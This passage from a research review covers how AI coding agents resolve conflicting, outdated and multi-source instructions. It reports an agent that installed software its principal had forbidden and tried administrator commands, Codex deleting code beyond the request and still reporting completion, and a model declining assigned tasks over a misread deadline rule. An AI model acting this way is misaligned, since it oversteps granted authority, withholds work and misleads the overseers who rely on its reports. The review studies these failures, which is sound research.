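| A beats B | 50% | 50% |
| A beats C | 70% | 70% |
| B beats C | 70% | 70% |
| Winner among all three | A 50%, B 20%, C 30% | A 20%, B 50%, C 30% |

The two models behave identically in every pairwise test, but when all three instructions are present, one usually follows A and the other usually follows B. Luce's choice rule predicts about 41% each for A and B and 18% for C, which is wrong for both models.

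Results from pairs partly predicted how real models resolved larger conflicts. In every configuration, forecasts of these conflicts improved when they accounted for whether an instruction came before or after the task. Adding a strength for each source helped on both gpt-oss models and in 10 of 14 Qwen 3.5 configurations, but in only 3 of 10 Qwen 3 configurations, where order matters most. On the scale used to score forecasts, a uniform guess gets 0% and the frequencies observed for each order of sources get 100%. Forecasts based on order and the task's place scored 60% to 76% on Qwen 3 but only 6% to 32% on gpt-oss.

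Repeating an instruction in several sources helped about as much as expected from the strengths of the individual sources. The option with more sources behind it did better than expected in half the configurations, by at most 7 points.

### Noticing a conflict and reporting it

When two instructions conflicted, at most 2.92% of decided replies in any configuration mentioned the conflict or hedged about it. In one such reply, Qwen3.5-27B listed five conflicting instructions about which tool to use and chose the user's as "the most immediate and explicit". The researchers searched the replies for fixed phrases, so they may have missed some mentions, and they did not search the models' reasoning.

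Laddha and colleagues did not test proprietary models such as Claude, Gemini and OpenAI's GPT models. These models may resolve conflicts differently, and their providers can add text to the prompt that users never see. Most of the test instructions were only one line long.

In *ConInstruct*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied whether older proprietary models detect a conflict and, separately, whether they tell the user about it. They wrote 100 requests, such as for an email or a travel plan, and had GPT-4o add requirements and then others that contradicted them. One request asked for an email of exactly five sentences and later for at least ten. People corrected GPT-4o's additions.

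The better models were usually correct when asked directly whether a request contained a conflict. DeepSeek-R1 had an F1 score of 91.5%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 87.3% and GPT-4o 84.9%. F1 combines the share of conflicts that a model finds with the share of the conflicts it reports that are real, and random guessing would score about 49%.

When asked only to carry out the request, the same models often didn't mention the conflicts. With one or two conflicts, GPT-4o wrote the text without mentioning them in 97.5% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, but it told the user in only 45% of cases, either by asking for clarification (36%) or by explaining how it had resolved the conflict (9%). Claude 3.5 Sonnet told the user more often when there were more conflicts, in 32% of cases with one or two and 64% with five or six.

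An instruction to check for conflicts and ask about them cut GPT-4o's silent answers from 97% to 4%, but the model then also asked for clarification on 40% of requests that had no conflict. That rate was 28% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 53% for GPT-4o mini.

ConInstruct also found that models favoured the later of two conflicting requirements in the same request, whereas WhoWins found that they favoured the earlier one within a single message. The two studies used different models and prompts. In WhoWins, both instructions came before the task. A ConInstruct request typically starts with the task, so a contradicting requirement at the end could look like a change of mind. Neither study tested this explanation, and for now there is no general rule about whether to put the more important instruction first or last.

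### Rules that arrive by different routes

A coding agent can receive a rule from its system prompt, a project file, the user, a tool description or a skill description. In *Harness-IF*, Huang, Que and colleagues (2026) tested which of these routes wins when two conflict. They wrote four pairs of conflicting rules and ran each pair twice, swapping the rules between the two routes so that neither always carried the easier one. Across nine models, 889 of 916 runs had a clear winner.

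System prompts, project files and user instructions tied for first, with a mean rank of 2.22, where 1 is best. Tool descriptions came next at 3.78 and skill descriptions last at 4.56. The tie fits neither a simple preference for the latest text, which would have put the user's instruction alone in first place, nor the strict instruction hierarchy, which would have put the system prompt there alone.

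The order holds for the models as a group, but only six of the nine reproduced it in full. Four invented conflicts are also a small basis for a general ranking. Still, a developer who puts an important rule in a skill's description should not expect it to override a contradicting line in AGENTS.md.

A model may also obey one of two conflicting rules because that rule matches what it would have done anyway. In a separate test without deliberate conflicts, Huang and colleagues identified rules that went against what models usually do unprompted. Twelve more recent models followed 72% to 86% of all rules but only 66% to 79% of those rules. A conflict test that always puts the more natural rule in the system prompt would therefore make the hierarchy look stronger than it is.

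### An override that came too late

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a conflict in a prompt for reviewing documents. The section on resources opened with an emphatic instruction to read a reference file. In four cases where the agent was tested without tools, it kept trying to open the file until it ran out of time.

The software improving the prompt first ended the section with a plain instruction not to open files when tools were unavailable. This fixed two of the four cases. The software then moved the instruction to the top and reworded it as a "superseding priority override" that applied regardless of any earlier instruction, and all four cases passed.

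Wahi concludes that an instruction's position determines its precedence. This fits WhoWins, where the first line had an advantage, but the new version also stated its priority explicitly and prohibited retries. Either change could have fixed the two remaining cases. Each pass rate also comes from a single run, and rerunning the same tests could change the result by one case.

### "Be resourceful" against a specific ban

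According to *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (Cuadros and Maiga, 2026), a vague general instruction can also override a precise one. The paper describes an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro in a university research group. Its guidelines included "Be resourceful before asking" and a requirement to ask first about anything uncertain. The guidelines did not cover installing software.

The agent had recommended installing a command-line tool. A second agent, which reviewed its work, objected, and the head of the group decided against the tool. The second agent passed the decision on as an instruction to "stand down", and the first agent acknowledged it.

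Six hours later, the head of the group forwarded a social media thread about the tool for discussion and asked for any insights from the day. The agent presented the tool as the answer to a configuration problem. The head replied "continué", meaning that the agent should keep talking. The agent wrote that it would install the tool "with your approval" and started at once. It added 107 unwanted skills, overwrote the list of existing skills, installed a system-wide package and tried to run a command as administrator. The head noticed and stopped it after twelve minutes.

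Cuadros and Maiga call this a "directive weighting error", in which the forwarded thread made the general instruction to be resourceful more prominent than the specific ban. The logs don't show why the agent acted as it did. It had favoured the tool from the start, and it may have taken "continué" as new permission that replaced the ban. If the reply had been permission, the agent would have been following the instruction hierarchy, because a user can withdraw an earlier decision. But the hierarchy does not help a model work out whether a user has done so.

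### Two lines in one rules file

*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* tested a rules file in which one line required idempotency keys and another told agents to do exactly what each task asked. With this file, Codex CLI's score fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. Codex required a key on routes that the tasks had not mentioned. The hidden tests never sent one, so the service rejected their requests, while Codex's own tests sent a key and passed. The problem carried over into later steps. Claude Code, Gemini CLI and OpenCode followed the task instead, and their scores each changed by less than 2.5 points.

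The conflict was accidental, but there is fairly strong evidence that it caused the drop. Codex lost points in 6 of 12 projects, and it mentioned the extra requirement in its messages in all six. With a neutral file of about the same length, it passed every hidden test.

It is less clear that Codex was wrong. The file also included an instruction to choose the strictest reading of anything ambiguous, and the study's author calls Codex's choice defensible. The hidden tests followed the author's reading of the tasks. The order of the instructions can't explain why the four agents disagreed, since they all had identical copies of the file.

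Codex reported that the service now required a key, and in some messages it attributed this to the repository's rules. A developer who read those messages carefully could have found the cause, even though Codex reported the work as complete.

### What to do about contradictions

OpenAI's advice to audit skills and instruction files, like Anthropic's rewriting of its own system prompt, treats contradictions as something for developers to remove.

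Stating which instruction takes precedence helps, and OpenAI also recommends it. In one WhoWins experiment, each instruction had a priority number, and the system message included the rule that the lower number wins. Among replies that followed one of the two instructions, Qwen3.5-122B obeyed this rule 95% of the time with reasoning on, up from 76% without it. The larger gpt-oss model obeyed it 94% of the time. If replies that followed neither instruction count as failures, the 95% and 94% fall to 79% for Qwen and 72% for gpt-oss, and no model reached 95%. Zhu and colleagues had more success with their written rule that took precedence over existing code.

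Asking the agent to report conflicts while it works is harder to get right, because the models tested in ConInstruct interrupted users over conflicts that did not exist when asked to do so. OpenAI's version is narrower and applies only when a skill makes the model stop or change course.

A developer could instead have a model check the whole prompt for contradictions before any agent uses it. The better models in ConInstruct were good at finding contradictions when that was their only task, and a false alarm would take the developer a minute to read instead of interrupting every user. But the requests in ConInstruct averaged only 139 words before the conflicts were added. Contradictions between a system prompt, two instruction files and a dozen skills could be much harder to find.

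## What happens when instructions are out of date

Coding agents usually follow an outdated instruction file, even when they have just read code that contradicts it. Xu and Wu reversed this by adding one sentence, but it would do harm in a project where the file is right and the code is old. Similarly, agents that rely on saved notes seldom check a note that sounds settled. Rules can also stay in a prompt long after newer models have stopped making the mistakes the rules were meant to prevent.

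### How instruction files go stale

If a developer renames a function and misses one call to it, a test will probably fail, but an old name left in AGENTS.md has no effect until an agent reads it.

*A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 441 private repositories at 27 companies. Only 217 of them had any files that configure an AI tool, and 73.8% of those files had no commits after the first. An unchanged file can still be correct, and some files may have been quite new when the data ended, since the histories cover about 14 months.

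Rules change more often in open-source projects built with AI code editors such as Cursor. Cai, Li and colleagues analysed 1,540 rule changes in such projects for *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (2026), and more than half expanded or enriched the text. Developers tend to correct an AI's mistakes by adding prohibitions rather than editing existing rules, so a file with many recent commits can still contain old lines. In Chakrabarti's study of 1,867 repositories, cited by Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, older instructions were less likely to be deleted than newer ones.

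Treude and Baltes (2026), in *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, used a program to check instruction files for one kind of staleness, names that have disappeared from the code. The program extracts the names of functions, files and other code elements from an instruction file, then searches for them in the current code and in the code from when the instruction file was first committed. It counts a name as stale if it appears in the earlier code but not in the current code. It found at least one stale name in 82 of 356 public repositories (23.0%).

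By this measure, only 230 of 18,048 references (1.27%) were stale. When one of the researchers checked 50 of the flagged references by hand, 32 were actually stale, 12 were false alarms and 6 were unclear. The checker also misses any name added to the file in a later edit. It can't detect that a line such as "Use print() for progress messages" is out of date, because `print()` still exists in Python even if the team has decided against using it.

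Instructions also go out of date in busy, well-maintained projects. Xu and Wu found that Supabase, a database company, had moved its dashboard to version 19 of the React library while a skill still described it as using version 18. The skill also included an instruction to skip React 19 patterns, and nobody corrected the skill for 13 days. OpenAI deleted a document from its Codex CLI repository, but for another 24 days an AGENTS.md file there included an instruction to keep that document up to date.

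### print() against logging

Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects that cover 16 kinds of convention, such as how to store amounts of money or signal an error. In each project, the agent has to add a feature that involves four or five choices on which the file and the code disagree. The request describes only what the feature should do. Claude Code ran Claude Sonnet 5.5, and Codex CLI ran GPT-6 Sol.

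In one project, the conflict between `print()` and logging unfolds like this:

1. Claude Code puts CLAUDE.md in a user message before the request. One line is "Report warnings and status messages with print()."
2. The model opens the existing code and finds that it reports events with `logger.info(...)`.
3. It writes the new feature with `print()`.
4. In its final reply, it points out that the existing code uses logging while the file asks for print.

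The feature works, but its messages bypass the logging system that the rest of the program uses.

Without the added sentence, agents followed the stale file in 649 of 720 choices (90.1%). Both agents followed it more than half the time in 14 of the 16 kinds of convention. The exceptions were money and configuration, where Claude Code followed it less than half the time.

| | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
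|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's choices that matched the code | 7.5% | 94.4% |
| Codex CLI's choices that matched the code | 0.8% | 88.3% |
| All choices that matched the code | 4.2% | 91.4% |
| Claude Code runs that reported a conflict | 79 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Codex CLI runs that reported a conflict | 2 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Codex CLI runs that rewrote existing code | 20 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| Runs that passed the tests | 89.4% | 100% |

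Noticing that CLAUDE.md conflicted with the code barely helped Claude Code avoid following outdated instructions. In the 79 runs where it reported the conflict, 86.2% of its choices still matched the file. In one reply, it listed four existing modules whose conventions "go against CLAUDE.md", implying that the code needed correcting.

Codex CLI sometimes acted on that view. In the 20 runs where it rewrote existing code, it removed a median of 198 lines from nine files, although the user had asked only for a new feature. The project's original tests then failed in 17 of the 20 runs. In one of these, AGENTS.md specified plain text constants, so Codex removed a type called `Column` that the tests imported. The failures show that the rewrites broke something other code relied on, but they don't prove that the new code was faulty, because a developer who wanted this change would have updated the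 tests as well.

### When the added sentence would mislead

A sentence in the user's personal instruction file, which applies to every project, can cover cases where a repository's documentation and code disagree. It tells the agent to "follow the conventions used in the existing code" and to list each inconsistency in its final reply, so nobody has to find the outdated line beforehand.

But in all 40 projects, it was the file that was outdated. If a team decides to replace `print()` with logging and adds the rule to CLAUDE.md before changing the old modules, an agent with the sentence would probably keep writing `print()`. In this situation, agents in the study by Zhu and colleagues almost always obeyed a written rule that took precedence over the code.

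The results allow a rough estimate of when the sentence is worth adding. Let *s* be the share of disagreements in which the file is the outdated side, and assume that agents behave the same way whichever side is old. The share of correct choices is then

$$\text{without the sentence: } 0.04s + 0.90(1-s)$$

$$\text{with the sentence: } 0.91s + f(1-s)$$

Here *f* is how often agents still follow the file when given the sentence (at most 0.09). The two are equal when *s* is about one half, so the sentence improves the average choice only if the file is outdated in more than about half of disagreements. Nobody has measured that share. The estimate also counts every wrong choice equally, although an unwanted rewrite does more damage than a stray `print()`. The list of inconsistencies is useful either way, because a developer can use it to correct whichever side is wrong.

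Xu and Wu suggest that the makers of coding agents put the same rule in their system prompts. The rule would then also apply to every team in the middle of a migration. Such a team could state in its own file that a new rule takes precedence over existing code, but no study has tested whether agents follow that statement when a general rule contradicts it.

### Why the file wins

Xu and Wu attribute their results to models learning to rank user messages, which contain the instruction file, above tool output, which contains the code. They correctly predicted that agents would follow the file even after noticing that it conflicted with the code, and that a sentence with the same rank as the file would reverse the outcome.

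Other explanations fit these results equally well. The instruction hierarchy settles conflicts between instructions, and a line of code that calls `logger.info` isn't an instruction. An agent may also assume that the file records what the team wants and that the code hasn't been updated to match.

An earlier experiment suggests that rank is not the whole explanation. In *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026) put ten engineering rules in a project file called STYLE.md. The existing code contradicted either four or all ten of them. The agents probably received both the rules and the code as tool output, since STYLE.md was an ordinary file and the tasks told them to reread it. They still followed the written rule on every contested decision in all 39 trials. The trials covered three models in one harness, plus a second harness.

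Agents followed STYLE.md even in some trials where it asked for the worse practice and the existing code showed the better one. They stored money as floating-point numbers, which can cause rounding errors, although the existing code counted in whole cents.

This isn't a clean test of rank either, because an instruction to reread STYLE.md may have given the file some of the user's authority. Mohammadi and colleagues leave the cause open. The form of the guidance may also matter. In the study by Zhu and colleagues, a code example in the task description worked much less reliably than a written rule in the same place, although the rule also included a statement that it took precedence. A better test would put the same line in CLAUDE.md, in a README that the agent opens without being told to, and in a comment in the code.

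### A stale file or no file

Mohammadi and colleagues also measured what a wrong standard costs. The existing code showed the better practice in all three conditions, and they counted how often agents used it across 3,385 decisions:

| Written standard | Decisions that used the better practice |
|---|---|
| Agrees with the code | 100% |
| None | 33% |
| Asks for the worse practice | 0% |

They conclude that deleting an outdated convention file is better than leaving it in place. That holds for a file like theirs, which was wrong on every contested point, but most real files contain both right and wrong rules. If agents follow every rule in a file, they make the better choice as often as the rules are right, compared with 33% of the time without the file. On these figures, a team that has to keep or delete the whole file should keep it unless more than two-thirds of its rules are wrong. Deleting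 only the outdated rules would be better still.

The 33% is surprisingly low, given that the agents in the study by Zhu and colleagues almost always copied a convention used throughout the existing code. Those agents copied mainly from code close to what they were writing, so the location of the examples may explain the difference.

Data from real projects also give some reason not to delete instruction files hastily. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues examined open-source repositories whose first AI tool was a coding agent. Code complexity rose by 53% in those with no committed AI configuration and by 27% in those with some. The files may not have caused the difference, because teams that write them may be more careful in general, and only 3.8% of the configured repositories in this comparison had committed their first file before adopting the agent.

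### Old limits in saved notes

The coding agents in these experiments had the contradicting evidence in front of them. An agent that relies on saved notes may have to go and look for it. Nakayashiki (2026), in *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, tested this with an agent that plans growth for a fictional software company. It inherits six one-line notes from earlier sessions. One of them records that discounts brought in new accounts but lowered renewals, and warns against using them again. The test has three steps:

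1. The agent chooses up to two notes whose original records it wants to see.
2. An archive returns those records, along with any newer record that has replaced them. A newer analysis has traced the drop in renewals to an error and approved discounts.
3. A competitor cuts its prices again, and the agent chooses one of five responses, including a discount.

Six Claude and GPT-5.6 models looked up the discount note in 20.1% of runs when it contained a warning and in 66.9% when it did not, even though the warning made the note more important to the decision. Choosing two notes at random would have included it in 33% of runs.

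As a result, 77.3% of decisions followed the outdated warning. All 32 agents that looked up the note with the correction chose the discount, compared with 2 of the 118 that did not. When Nakayashiki replaced one of the agent's two lookups with the discount record, the number of decisions that matched the newer record rose from 34 to 145 out of 150. Ten other models, nearly all from other organisations, showed the same pattern.

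The problem was specific to agents with few checks to spend:

| Lookups allowed | Runs that checked the discount note | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3% | 16.7% |
| 2 | 17.0% | 33.3% |
| 3 | 41.7% | 50.0% |
| 4 | 88.7% | 66.7% |

Showing the date of the latest record beside each note did not clearly help. What helped was a one-sentence rule to prefer notes that state a limit on one of the actions the agent is considering, even though the rule did not identify which note was outdated. With two lookups, the rule raised the number of decisions that matched the newer record from 16 to 150 out of 150. A similar rule to prefer the oldest notes changed nothing.

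The perfect score overstates how well the rule works. Only three of the six notes in that version stated a limit, so an agent that followed the rule and picked two of the three at random would have found the right one two-thirds of the time. With a single lookup, agents found it in 43.7% of runs, compared with 33% by chance. The outdated limit also concerned the action that the competitor's price cut made attractive. Agents following a rule to check relevant limits could miss an outdated note about something else.

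Nakayashiki wrote the outdated note for the experiment, so the results don't show how often this happens in practice. The system prompt also described the notes as generally reliable. Where that is true, an agent may be right to use most of its checks elsewhere.

### Rules that outlive their purpose

A rule can also go out of date because the model has changed, as Anthropic and OpenAI found with prompts they had written for older models. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi tested this by replaying five past failures from the personal repository that three agent tools edited daily. Each replay used a copy of the repository from just before the fix, with and without that fix, and ran three times in each condition. These are the results for Claude Sonnet 5.5:

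| Original failure | Fix | Failures without the fix | Failures with the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left outdated counts of skills in the documentation | Check at commit | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| Quoted a decision that a later entry had reversed | Written rule | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Used a forbidden dash in a cover letter | Check at commit | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Wiped unsaved notes with a Git command | Hook | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
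| Greatly overestimated how long a task would take | Written rule | Declined the task | Declined the task |

Only the rule about reversed decisions looks obsolete on this evidence. Both conditions included a written ban on the dash, so that replay tested only the check. The agent didn't try the destructive Git command in any run, so the hook never had to block it.

The fifth replay failed because another rule makes agents put off non-essential work when a deadline is near. The copied repository contained old deadlines, but the agent read the current date from the computer and treated the deadlines as imminent. Sonnet 5.5 declined the task in all six runs.

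Executable checks did better than written rules here, but the evidence for comparing them is limited. The check on skill counts blocked the commit in both completed runs and printed the correct number, and the agent then fixed every count. An older model, Claude Sonnet 5, drafted one letter with a forbidden dash, and a check caught that too. Claude Sonnet 4.5 overestimated running times in two of three runs with a written rule against it, and in two of three without the rule. No replay compared a written rule alone with a check alone on the same failure, and a commit check could hardly test a time estimate. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi cites stronger evidence from ContextCov, which turns written instructions into executable checks and raised compliance from 67.0% to 88.3%.

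A check can also stay correct when facts change. The one for skills counts the files on disk each time it runs, so it contains no number that can go out of date. But each check covers only one kind of error, and after each new check, a different kind of outdated documentation turned up within one to nine days. Outdated documentation accounted for 48 of the 118 agent failures in the repository's records, 35 of them found on a single day of audits.

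A model can audit documentation for stale statements that no program can check. In a test with 47 known stale statements, one audit by Sonnet 5.5 found about half on average, and three audits together found 64%. In every audit, at least 93% of the findings were correct. Across nine audits, three models found 30 of the 37 statements that contradicted another current file, but just 2 of the 5 whose staleness was visible only in the project's history. The test may have been somewhat easy, because an earlier AI audit had already found 22 of the 47.

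Hassanzadeh Aliabadi recommends recording which model made each rule necessary and replaying the original failure after an upgrade. The 30 main replays took ten minutes and cost about $3.55. But three runs without the mistake are not enough to justify removing a rule, because a mistake that still happens in one run out of five has a 51% chance (0.8³) of not appearing in three runs. It would take 59 runs without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a mistake happens in fewer than 5% of runs. At the same price per run, that would cost about $7 per rule.
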